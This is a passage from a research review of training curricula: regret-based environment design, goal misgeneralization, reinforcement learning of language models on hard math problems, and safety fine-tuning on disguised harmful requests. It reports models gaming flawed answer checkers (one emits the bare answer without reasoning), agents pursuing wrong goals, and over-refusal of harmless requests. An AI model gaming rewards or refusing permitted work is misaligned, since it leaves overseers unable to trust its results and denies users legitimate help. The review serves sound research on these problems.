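A partial clue can be enough to make the same action best in training and in real use. Suppose a frost warning appears on 80% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. After a warning, the probability of ice is about 30% in real use and 77% in training, so driving slowly is best in both. Without a warning, the probability is about 1% in real use and 9% in training, both below the 10% threshold, so driving fast is best in both.

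Jiang and colleagues derive the general condition from the expected value of an action given what the agent has observed so far:

value(action) = Σ over conditions of P(condition | observations) × value(action, condition).

Oversampling changes the probability of each condition given the agent's observations, unless those observations already identify the condition with certainty. The best policy therefore stays the same if the agent can identify the condition from its observations and training includes every condition that occurs in real use.

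### How SAMPLR corrects the distortion

The simplest correction is to keep the hidden condition at its real frequency and let the training method choose everything else, such as the shape of the road. The car then learns the right speed for a typical road, but it gets little practice on ice.

Jiang and colleagues' method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the agent practice on ice without learning that ice is common. It works as follows:

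1. Choose a training road by estimated regret, even if it has far more ice than usual.
2. At each moment, calculate the probability of ice from the agent's observations so far and the real frequency of ice.
3. Draw a fictitious version of the road using these probabilities, and simulate the agent's next action on it.
4. Train the agent on the fictitious result.
5. Carry out the same action on the chosen road to determine what the agent observes next.

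In the example, the chance of ice is 5% before the agent has observed anything, so driving fast earns 7.5 on average in the fictitious results, no matter how many training roads are icy. After the car skids, the calculated probability of ice rises, and the agent learns what to do in that situation.

If training reaches an equilibrium, SAMPLR's policy is close to the best possible for the real frequencies, even in situations that arise only on rare tasks, whereas random sampling guarantees only good average performance. SAMPLR requires a simulator that can return to any exact state, and the developer must know the real frequencies or estimate them from data.

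### Experiments with fruit and black ice

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross up to eight rooms and then eat either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct 70% of the time and earned 3, while the banana was correct 30% of the time and earned 10. Always choosing the banana was best, with an average return of 3.0 versus 2.1 for the apple. Agents trained on random tasks struggled to get through the rooms, and their return leveled off at about 1.0. PLR did worse because it kept changing which fruit was usually correct in training. When Jiang and colleagues fixed the fruit at its real frequency and let PLR choose only the rooms, the agent learned to choose the banana and solved more complex layouts. In this experiment, SAMPLR is equivalent to that correction because the correct fruit affects only the final reward.

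The second experiment used simulated racing tracks with patches of black ice. The agent could not see the ice and could not accelerate or brake on it. On average, ice covered about 6% of a track. Jiang and colleagues then tested the agents on longer tracks modeled on Formula 1 circuits. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random sampling | PLR | PLR with real ice frequency | SAMPLR |
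|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR performed best at every above-normal level of ice and matched the simple correction under normal conditions. Practice on rare, icy tracks therefore improved results on those tracks without lowering the average.

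But PLR gave its agents less ice than random sampling did, so its poor results do not show the excessive caution of the icy-road example. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agents had higher regret on ice-free tracks because those tracks allow much higher returns. The experiment shows that a regret-based method can distort the mix of conditions, but here it undersampled the dangerous one. The difference between PLR and random sampling under usual conditions was small relative to the variation between runs. SAMPLR also had the advantage of a second simulator that reproduced the environment perfectly, which a developer may not have.

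### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Regret can also help with tasks that are rare but reveal what an agent has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs there does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the corner-seeking mouse still runs skillfully to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, where an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The corner plays the same role as the background in the Waterbirds images.

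Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems that allow for imperfect training, where the final policy's result is within some small ε of the best possible.

The first theorem concerns average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If at most a share ε of training tasks separate the two goals, training can end with a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal. Such a policy loses at most 1 on each separating task and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most ε. The average loss can be much larger in real use, exceeding 0.45 if 90% of tasks there separate the goals and the policy loses more than 0.5 on each of those. The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible, since it does not model which of the acceptable policies training will produce.

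The second theorem covers training that minimizes the largest regret on any task. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return in real use is also within ε of the best possible, however common the separating tasks are there. This is because an agent that can see which task it faces could, in principle, have zero regret on all of them. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every task, and therefore on every mixture of tasks.

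The same value of ε is much harder to achieve in the second theorem, because the policy must do well on every task instead of only on average. The theorem doesn't show that such a policy is easy to find. The bound is also weaker when the agent cannot see everything, because it must then include the regret that no single policy can avoid, which was 4.5 in the icy-road example.

Both the theory and the experiments assume that training can include some separating tasks and that the reward is correct on them. The reward may be wrong on these tasks, since developers are most likely to overlook mistakes in rare situations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests also minimizing the largest regret over uncertainty about how closely the training reward tracks the true one, but leaves this to future work.

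### How many separating tasks are enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds to test the theory. They varied the share of separating tasks in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents only on separating tasks.

| Environment | Intended goal | Likely wrong goal | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
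| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect too many keys | About 10% |

Ordinary random sampling failed in two of the three environments until about 10% of the tasks separated the goals. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded when only 1% of tasks did. These methods usually selected separating tasks much more often than random sampling would, because an agent with the wrong goal has high regret on them.

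How well the methods worked depended on how regret was estimated. The practical estimate was the highest return the agent had ever earned on a task minus its current average return on that task. The researchers also calculated the true maximum return with a program that solved each maze. When regret was computed from this exact maximum, agents trained with ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three environments, even when only one task in 100,000 distinguished between the goals.

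In the environment with keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random sampling. Most training tasks there had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the separating tasks had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent rarely earns a high return on a separating task by chance, so its best past result can be far below the true maximum. The method then underestimates the agent's regret and samples the task too rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL did worse than PLR because it can modify tasks, which let it follow the misleading estimates further.

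PLR replays only tasks it has already drawn, so it cannot help if the training distribution contains no separating tasks. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary task into a separating one either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such changes, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the original distribution had no separating tasks.

### When regret stops falling

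Even when regret is calculated exactly, favoring high-regret tasks can select ones from which the agent has nothing left to learn. Beukman, Coward and colleagues illustrate this in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) with a T-shaped maze whose goal is at the left or right end, hidden from the agent. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0 on average. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret remains 1 however long the agent trains.

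Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the agent earns between 0 and 0.9. Regret there is at most 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The resulting policy minimizes the largest regret, but a policy that guesses in the T-shaped mazes and solves all the ordinary ones does so equally well.

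Earlier in this report, subtracting the best achievable loss kept a purely random task from dominating training. That subtraction fails here because the two T-shaped mazes count as separate tasks, and the best policy for each one always goes to the correct end. If they counted as a single task with a random goal, guessing would be the best policy and have zero regret. Whether regret removes the effect of chance depends on how the developer defines a task.

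In one experiment by Beukman and colleagues, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64, and the adversary could reveal or hide the answer. A correct pull earned 1 and a wrong one −1 when the answer was visible, and the rewards were 10 and −10 when it was hidden. Guessing a hidden answer therefore has a regret of about 19.7, while regret with a visible answer is never above 2. PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers, even though it had exact regrets. The agent guessed as well as possible when the answer was hidden, but failed when it was visible.

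Their solution, ReMiDi, trains in rounds. The first round minimizes the largest regret as usual. Each later round excludes tasks that look the same to the agent as those already covered and, as far as possible, leaves the agent's behavior in earlier situations unchanged. Beukman and colleagues prove that, if each round reaches equilibrium, the agent keeps its original guarantee and its largest regret on the remaining tasks never rises. In the lever experiment, the ReMiDi agent chose correctly every time it could see the answer and did as well as the PLR agent when it could not.

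They also tested four simulated robots on a mixture of ordinary walking tasks and tasks where the robot had no way to know the required action. On ordinary walking, average returns ranged from −50 to 126 with PLR and from 193 to 344 with ReMiDi. Robots trained against an adversary that minimized return did about as badly as those trained with PLR.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce stagnation, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In those benchmarks, a single policy can often do well on all the tasks, and inaccurate regret estimates may prevent training from focusing on a few of them. The researchers expect stagnation to matter more as regret estimates improve and environments become more complex. SAMPLR would not necessarily prevent it, because SAMPLR assumes that training continues to include every kind of task,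 while a regret-maximizing adversary may stop choosing some of them.

### Scoring tasks by learnability

Practical regret estimates can also favor tasks the agent has already mastered. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates on a simulated robot that navigates by laser distance readings. One was the highest return seen on a task minus the return that the agent's critic predicted. The other averaged the amounts by which the agent did better than its critic had predicted. Across 2,500 tasks with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first estimate did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a task, and it rose slightly with the agent's success rate. The second correlated only weakly with how much the agent could learn. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic predicts returns poorly because the robot sees so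 little of its surroundings.

They replace regret with a score called learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate on the task. The first factor is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. A task that the agent solves half the time has the highest score, 0.25. A success rate of 90% gives 0.09, and a task that the agent always or never solves gets zero.

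Sampling for Learnability (SFL) runs the agent on many random tasks, typically 5,000, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability scores. It then trains the agent for a while on a mixture of these tasks and new random ones, typically half of each, before selecting a new set. The random tasks ensure that no kind of task disappears from training.

Rutherford and colleagues measured robustness with a version of CVaR. They ran each agent ten times on each of 10,000 random, solvable tasks and selected the share α of tasks where it had the lowest success rates. They then ran the agent again on those tasks, so that bad luck in the first attempts would not affect the result. In the single-robot simulation, SFL had higher success rates than PLR, ACCEL and random sampling over a wide range of α, and all methods had about the same average success rate on the full set.

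Another test supports using regret as an objective when developers can calculate it. Rutherford and colleagues removed the unsolvable tasks and scored the rest by the agent's failure rate, which is close to the true regret. This worked about as well as SFL. When unsolvable tasks were included, the same method did poorly because it gave them high scores.

SFL needs extra runs to measure success rates, and Rutherford and colleagues designed it for deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. It also doesn't solve the problem of hidden information. An agent that guesses in the T-shaped mazes succeeds half the time, so these mazes get the highest possible learnability even though the agent can't improve on them. Scoring by learnability is nevertheless spreading to other settings. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose training environments,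 and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) compares its role in training language models to the role of regret in designing environments.

### Missing keys and declining learners

Learnability can also miss rare skills. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) added a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few it must fetch the key and open the door to reach the goal. On test mazes that required the key, agents trained with SFL did poorly, and those trained with PLR using either of the two common regret estimates did extremely poorly.

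One proposed estimate of regret uses missed opportunities. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze, the prediction rises to 0.8 near the key, and the agent then turns away and fails. If the critic is accurate and the maze is deterministic, a better policy could have earned at least 0.8, so the regret at the start is at least 0.5. The score averages a version of this calculation over the whole attempt. With this estimate, PLR did better than all the earlier methods in the comparison.

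An inaccurate critic may predict a high return in an unsolvable maze, so Mead and colleagues give any maze the agent has never solved a score of zero. This also excludes solvable mazes that are still too difficult. They improved results further with an adversary that builds each maze while the agent explores it, making it easier to learn which parts cause difficulty. The adversary's advantage was greatest in larger mazes, where random generation rarely produces a useful arrangement of key and door, but training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

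Learning can also stall because the agent's network has become worse at learning. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on varied physics puzzles with PLR. In the most complex version, PLR kept prioritizing puzzles with low learnability and low success rates, much as in regret stagnation. At the same time, the network's parameters grew, its internal representations became less varied, and its critic became worse at ranking outcomes.

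They then limited the size of the parameters and had the critic predict a distribution over possible returns instead of a single number. These changes raised both success rates and returns with PLR, SFL and ACCEL, without altering how any of the methods chose tasks. This shows that an agent may fail to improve on hard tasks because of how it learns, though it does not prove that growing parameters caused the stagnation.

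## Experiments on reinforcement learning of language models with hard problems

Like simulated agents, language models can learn from their own attempts, usually at mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. In this section, a task is one such problem, and it is hard if the model has a low pass rate, meaning that few of its attempts are correct. Training on hard problems has worked well when the model already solved them occasionally. Problems it almost never solved usually helped little, and a few made the model much worse.

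### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most of the experiments below use one version of it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One training step works as follows:

1. Sample several attempts at the same problem, often eight.
2. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not.
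3. Compute each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Make the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the text of the others less likely.

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need a critic. It also limits how much each step can change the model and uses a penalty to keep the model close to its starting version.

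If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, give the chance of a mixed group, for a pass rate p and G attempts, as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% |
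| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem with a pass rate of 0.95 also gives a mixed group 34% of the time. With two attempts, the chance of a mixed group is 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability score used for simulated agents.

When eight attempts at a hard problem include both successes and failures, there is usually only one success. If k of the eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((8 − k)/k), and each wrong one has −√(k/(8 − k)). With four successes, the advantages are 1 and −1. With one success, the seven failures have −0.38 each, and the correct attempt has about 2.65, which is the strongest reinforcement possible in a group of eight.

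Training on hard problems risks rewarding faulty reasoning because the checker tests only the final answer. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of reaching the right answer to any problem through faulty reasoning. If it also solves a problem by sound reasoning 50% of the time, about 4% of its rewarded attempts are faulty. If it does so only 1% of the time, two thirds are faulty.

### Experiments that favor hard problems

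In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye asked which tenth of a dataset is best to train on. They used GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school math problems, and estimated each model's pass rates from five attempts per problem. They then trained for 1,000 steps on the easiest, middle, hardest or a random tenth. The table gives the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
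|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 36.5 |
| Middle tenth | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 39.4 |
| Random tenth | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| Hardest tenth | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems worked best for all four models. The abstract reports gains of up to 47%, but the largest gain in the paper's tables is 40.3 points. The advantage over training on a random tenth, the closest comparison to ordinary training, was only 1 to 5 points. On a second task, tracking objects through a series of swaps, the advantage was 4 to 15 points for the three models tested, though the test set had only about 125 problems.

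Hard problems help because they keep producing mixed groups. For the first three models, 30% to 40% of training steps on the hardest GSM8K problems produced mixed groups, compared with 4% to 8% on the easiest. Llama started with lower accuracy, and even the easiest problems produced mixed groups in 21% of steps, so the choice of problems mattered less.

Two of the results are weaker than they look. A gain of 39.4 points means that Qwen3-14B started at 60.6% or less, which is low for a model of its size on grade-school problems, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on a much harder competition only when trained on the hardest tenth of problems, but that test had 15 questions, and the model went from solving five to solving six.

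*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to about 14,000 math problems. It groups the problems into ten levels of difficulty by how often the model has recently solved them at least once in eight attempts, so problems change groups as the model improves. One method multiplies the advantages in each group by the group's weight. A second method keeps the weights equal but makes more attempts at problems in some groups, without raising the average number of attempts. The table shows pass@8, the percentage of test problems that the model solves at least once in eight attempts.

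| Model | GRPO | Group weights | Group-specific number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The relative gains are 9% to 13%. The group weights also raised the average accuracy of single attempts on every benchmark reported for each model. In a smaller test on MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. The main comparison uses the best checkpoint from each training run, which may somewhat inflate all the figures.

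However, the method did not concentrate on the hardest problems. Early in training, its weights favored problems that the model solved more often than average, probably because the weights depend on GRPO's training loss, and a group of attempts that all fail contributes almost nothing to that loss. The results therefore support giving extra weight to problems at the edge of a model's ability, rather than to those it never solves.

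### Experiments that favor easier problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on subsets of MATH that the researchers sorted by how the starting model did in up to eight attempts. The table gives average percent accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
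| None (starting model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Solved in all eight attempts | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Solved at least once in eight | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Unsolved in one attempt | 34.0 | 42.0 | 19.5 |
| Unsolved in two | 33.3 | 39.2 | 19.4 |
| Unsolved in four | 32.6 | 37.7 | 20.7 |
| Unsolved in eight | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

Training on the problems that a model solved at least once worked best. The paper's main text includes problems solved all eight times in this set, but its appendix leaves them out. In another comparison, training on easy and medium problems together also beat training on the full set. But the advantage over the full set is small. The smallest benchmark has 30 problems, so solving one more of them raises the average by 0.67 points, which is more than the 0.5-point advantage for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

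Training only on unsolved problems does much clearer harm. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 11.2 points lower than when it was trained on all the problems, and slightly lower than before training.

The same researchers then trained the smaller Qwen model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each level of difficulty. On a test of 500 MATH problems, the starting model scored 64.0%. The 20 runs with an easy or medium problem all scored higher, between 64.6% and 72.0%. The ten runs with a hard problem scored between 48.0% and 71.4%. In three of these, the model never received a reward. Of the other seven, four raised the score and three lowered it.

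The harm to small models that *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* found, described earlier, also appears in overall accuracy on MATH. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal trained models on either the three easiest difficulty levels or on all five. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 21.5% after training on the easiest three and 18.7% after training on all five. The scores were 38.4% and 36.6% with 1.5 billion parameters, and 46.9% and 47.0% with 3 billion. Even on the hardest level, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher when it had not trained on that level (14.9%) than when it had (12.5%).

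The smaller amount of data does not explain why training on the three easier levels worked better than training on all five, because a random sample of the same size from all five levels gave a worse result than the full set. But the researchers also gave larger rewards for correct answers to harder problems, so including those problems with equal rewards might have done less harm.

### Preference pairs are hard in a different way

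Other evidence in favor of easier data comes from preference training, where the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and does not require the model to make its own attempts.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that removing difficult pairs, those with high validation loss, improved DPO for four models on two datasets. Sorting the remaining pairs from easy to difficult made little further difference. Difficult pairs did more harm in the dataset known to contain mislabeled pairs, which fits the earlier results on classifiers with noisy labels.

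Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, counted a pair of answers as harder when the two were closer in quality. To separate difficulty from labeling errors, they assumed access to a perfect judge of quality. Easier pairs still gave better results in DPO, in GRPO and in training reward models, which score answers. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset, and the advantage was greater for smaller models.

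A model learns little about what makes an answer good from two answers of nearly equal quality, whether the question is easy or hard. A small quality gap is therefore different from a low pass rate, and these results do not contradict the finding that a model learns from math problems it solves only occasionally.

### Different meanings of "hardest"

Much of the disagreement over math problems comes from how studies select the hardest ones. The hardest tenth of GSM8K contains grade-school problems that the models could still solve occasionally. The hard set in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* contains competition problems that the model failed eight times in a row. In that study, results for both Qwen models got steadily worse as the number of failed attempts required to count a problem as "unsolved" rose from one to eight. A set defined by one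 failure still contains many problems that the model often solves.

Both sides therefore agree that problems with an intermediate pass rate are useful. They disagree mainly about which problems to call hard, because the hardest tenth of an easy dataset can be moderately difficult for the model. Yadav and colleagues used MATH's difficulty levels, which people assigned without reference to any model. Many level 5 problems may be almost impossible for a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only moderately hard for a larger one.

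Model size matters partly for this reason. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* found that the harm from the hardest levels disappeared at 3 billion parameters, and it expects hard problems to help models with more than 70 billion, though it tested none that large. No model in this section's experiments is known to have more than about 14 billion. Size alone does not explain the results, since training only on unsolved problems harmed the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters more than the one with 1.5 billion.

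### How reliable difficulty labels are

A few attempts give only a rough estimate of a pass rate. A problem with a true pass rate of 20% has a 17% chance of eight failures in a row, and a 33% chance of five. A hard set made up of problems that the model failed on every attempt will therefore contain some that it solves fairly often.

Chakma and colleagues measured how consistently two evaluations of the same model identify the same hard problems, using 1,023 MATH problems. They called a problem hard if its measured pass rate was at most 10%, and measured agreement as the number of problems in both hard sets divided by the number in at least one. They estimate an agreement of 0.63 with eight attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. At 0.63, two sets of 100 problems would have only about 77 in common. An agreement of 0.80 requires about 40 attempts per problem, and they project that 0.90 would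 require 242. These numbers depend on how many problems have pass rates near the threshold, so they will differ for other models and datasets.

Such errors probably affected the single-problem runs described above. The most helpful "hard" problem had a pass rate of 43% at the start of its run, although the model had failed it eight times when the researchers sorted the problems. The ten "easy" problems, which the model should have solved every time, had starting pass rates between 70% and 88%.

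Wrong answer keys are another source of error. One of the harmful hard problems is to calculate how much a man spends on pills over 14 days. The correct total is $574, but the answer key lists 41, the cost for one day. A model that reasons correctly always fails this problem, and a model is rewarded only if it gives the daily cost instead.

Unreliable labels do not necessarily ruin training. Chakma and colleagues compared two similar ways of choosing hard problems to remove. One removed about 5% of the usable training signal and the other about 28%, but the resulting models' accuracy differed by less than one point. The experiment was too small to measure differences of that size precisely.

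### Problems that stay hard despite correct attempts

A mixed group gives GRPO a training signal, but the model may still not learn to solve the problem. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied hard problems, defined as those with a starting pass rate below 10%. They called a problem unlearnable if its pass rate was still below 10% at the end of training, even though the model had solved it at least once along the way. To reduce noise, they counted a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if it got the same label in three training runs. The table gives percentages of all hard problems.

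| Model | Learnable | Unlearnable | Without any reward in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6 | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6 | 21.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2 | 16.7 | 47.2 |

Chen and colleagues first tested whether the model failed to learn these problems only because it had too few correct attempts. They sampled more attempts and reused old successes so that every group of eight contained exactly one correct attempt, but the model still did not improve on the unlearnable problems. Using groups of 64 attempts did not close the gap either, nor did training directly on correct solutions from another model. Relaxing GRPO's limits on how far the model can change also made no difference.

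Chen and colleagues then compared the parameter changes that would make each problem's correct attempts more likely. For unlearnable problems, these changes had little in common with those for other problems, so learning to solve the rest of the dataset barely helped the model solve the unlearnable ones. The researchers conclude that the model represents these problems poorly, and that reinforcement learning can hardly correct this.

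Chakma and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smallest model and found that the term "unlearnable" is too strong, since the pass rate on these problems rose by about 4 percentage points per 100 training steps, compared with 11 for learnable problems and 38 for easy ones. The set of unlearnable problems was also unstable, with 74 left after excluding every problem that went without a reward in any of five runs and 228 left after excluding only those that went without a reward in all five.

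Parameter changes were 2.3 times as similar among easy problems as among unlearnable ones. Part of this difference was a measurement problem, because hard problems have fewer correct attempts to average over. When Chakma and colleagues used equal numbers of correct attempts, the ratio fell to 1.5. This comparison had to leave out the problems with the fewest successes, so it covers only the easier part of the unlearnable set.

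Lack of practice does not fully explain the slow learning either. Unlearnable problems produced an average of 2.1 mixed groups per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable ones. But more than a fifth of the unlearnable problems had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem, and still improved slowly.

### More attempts at hard problems and the cost to easy ones

Giving a hard problem more weight has no effect when all attempts at it fail, because the weight multiplies an update of zero. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes more attempts at hard problems. With only a few attempts, a model can fail many problems that it would solve with more. In the paper's example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 26.5% of a set of problems in a single attempt, but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts.

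One version of their method works as follows:

1. Estimate each problem's pass rate p from earlier attempts, and never let the estimate reach zero.
2. Make a number of attempts proportional to 1/√p, within fixed limits.
3. Multiply the advantages by another factor of about 1/√p.

A problem with a pass rate of 4% gets four times as many attempts as one with 64%, if the limits allow it. Together, the two factors give it 16 times the weight. Another version keeps sampling until it has enough correct attempts. Xiong and colleagues report that their methods train models up to twice as fast as GRPO does with the same total number of attempts.

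The combined weight of 1/p corresponds to maximizing the average of log p instead of the average pass rate. This can sacrifice easy problems, because raising one problem from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another from 45% to 90%. A rise from 1% to 2% on a hard problem therefore offsets a drop from 90% to 45% on an easy one, although the average of the two pass rates falls from 45.5% to 23.5%. Using √p instead of log p gives hard problems less extra weight, and the same exchange would lower the objective.

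This trade-off arises only if the model cannot improve on both problems at once, as in the earlier example with a single adjustable number. In the experiments, training on hard problems does not consistently reduce performance on easy ones. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 75.8% on the easiest level when its training included the hardest levels, and 70.9% when it did not. The smaller models, however, did worse overall when they trained on all levels.

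Panaganti and colleagues derive a different rule for distributing attempts, which aims to make training less noisy. The best number of attempts per problem is proportional to the square root of the variance of its group's updates. If half the problems belong to a group with four times the variance of the other half, and the average is four attempts, the noisier problems should get about 5.3 attempts each and the others about 2.7. They estimate that allocating attempts this way reduced noise by 23% to 37% compared with giving every problem the same number.

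### Rewriting problems that are too hard

Developers can also change a hard problem so that the model sometimes solves it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reversed unsolved problems by hiding one number in the question, revealing the original answer, and asking for the hidden number. For example, "How much do three $2 notebooks cost?" would become "How many $2 notebooks cost $6?"

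Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rewritten problems gave an average accuracy of 36.9%, compared with 31.9% for training on the original unsolved problems. Training on the full dataset gave about the same accuracy as the rewritten problems, at 36.7% in the same comparison and 37.6% in the more detailed one. The rewritten set was also larger than the original set, because each number in a question can produce two rewritten problems, so some of the improvement may come from its size.

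Rewriting worked less well when the aim was to solve the original problems. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to write five similar problems for each unlearnable one and to break the unlearnable problems into smaller steps. The model learned the steps quickly but hardly improved on the original problems. They suggest more training on suitable text before reinforcement learning begins. In two models that had received such training, the parameter changes for hard problems were more similar to those for other problems, though Chen and colleagues did not test whether the models then learned the hard problems.

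### Exploiting the checker

If a model cannot solve a problem, it may find another way to earn the reward. The studies in this section contain little direct evidence that near-impossible problems make this more common. None of them trains the same model on solvable problems and on near-impossible ones, with the same flawed checker, and compares how often it exploits the flaw in each case.

The clearest case is one of the single-problem runs, in which the model had to find an angle in a geometric figure and earned a reward by writing the answer, 40, without any reasoning. After 58 training steps, its average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46. Its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems fell from 65.0% to 48.4%, so the habit spread well beyond the training problem. Responses shortened mostly in the first 20 steps, before accuracy dropped, and the researchers suggest watching response length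 as an early warning.

Chen and colleagues found milder signs across many problems. They had GPT-5-mini score the reasoning in attempts that reached the correct final answer. Even before training, the scores were lower for unlearnable problems than for learnable ones. In one attempt at finding the volume of a region, the model treated the region as a square, multiplied its area by an unrelated fraction and happened to get the right answer, 32. During training, the reasoning improved on learnable problems but stayed poor on many unlearnable ones.

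This shows that rewards for hard problems often go to faulty reasoning, but not that training made the reasoning worse. Chen and colleagues also observed that as training continued, the reward on some unlearnable problems jumped while accuracy on new problems fell. The model may have learned a shortcut, or it may have memorized the answers.

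## Experiments on safety training with the hardest harmful requests

Safety training teaches a language model not to help with harmful requests, and developers can choose the training data by looking at the model's own failures, as they do with math problems. In this section, a task is one harmful request, and it is hard if many of the model's answers to it are harmful. Training on hard requests greatly reduces harmful answers, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examines this problem, called over-refusal, in released models. In an experiment that compared the hardest requests with random ones, most of the over-refusal came from training only on harmful requests. Choosing the hardest ones added to it mainly when the training data also included harmless requests.

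### Ranking requests by the model's own answers

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. Both already refused most harmful requests, so the researchers used requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. They prepared the training data as follows:

1. Sample 64 answers from the model to each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests.
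2. Have three other models judge each answer, and count it as harmful if at least two of them call it harmful.
3. Keep only the requests that drew both harmful and safe answers.
4. Rank these requests by their share of harmful answers.
5. Pair each request with one of the model's own safe answers, which the model then learns to give.

With the larger model, 2,607 requests never drew a harmful answer and five always did, which left 2,388 that sometimes did. The third step resembles GRPO's need for groups with both successes and failures. But unlike the hardest math problems, almost none of these requests were beyond the model's ability.

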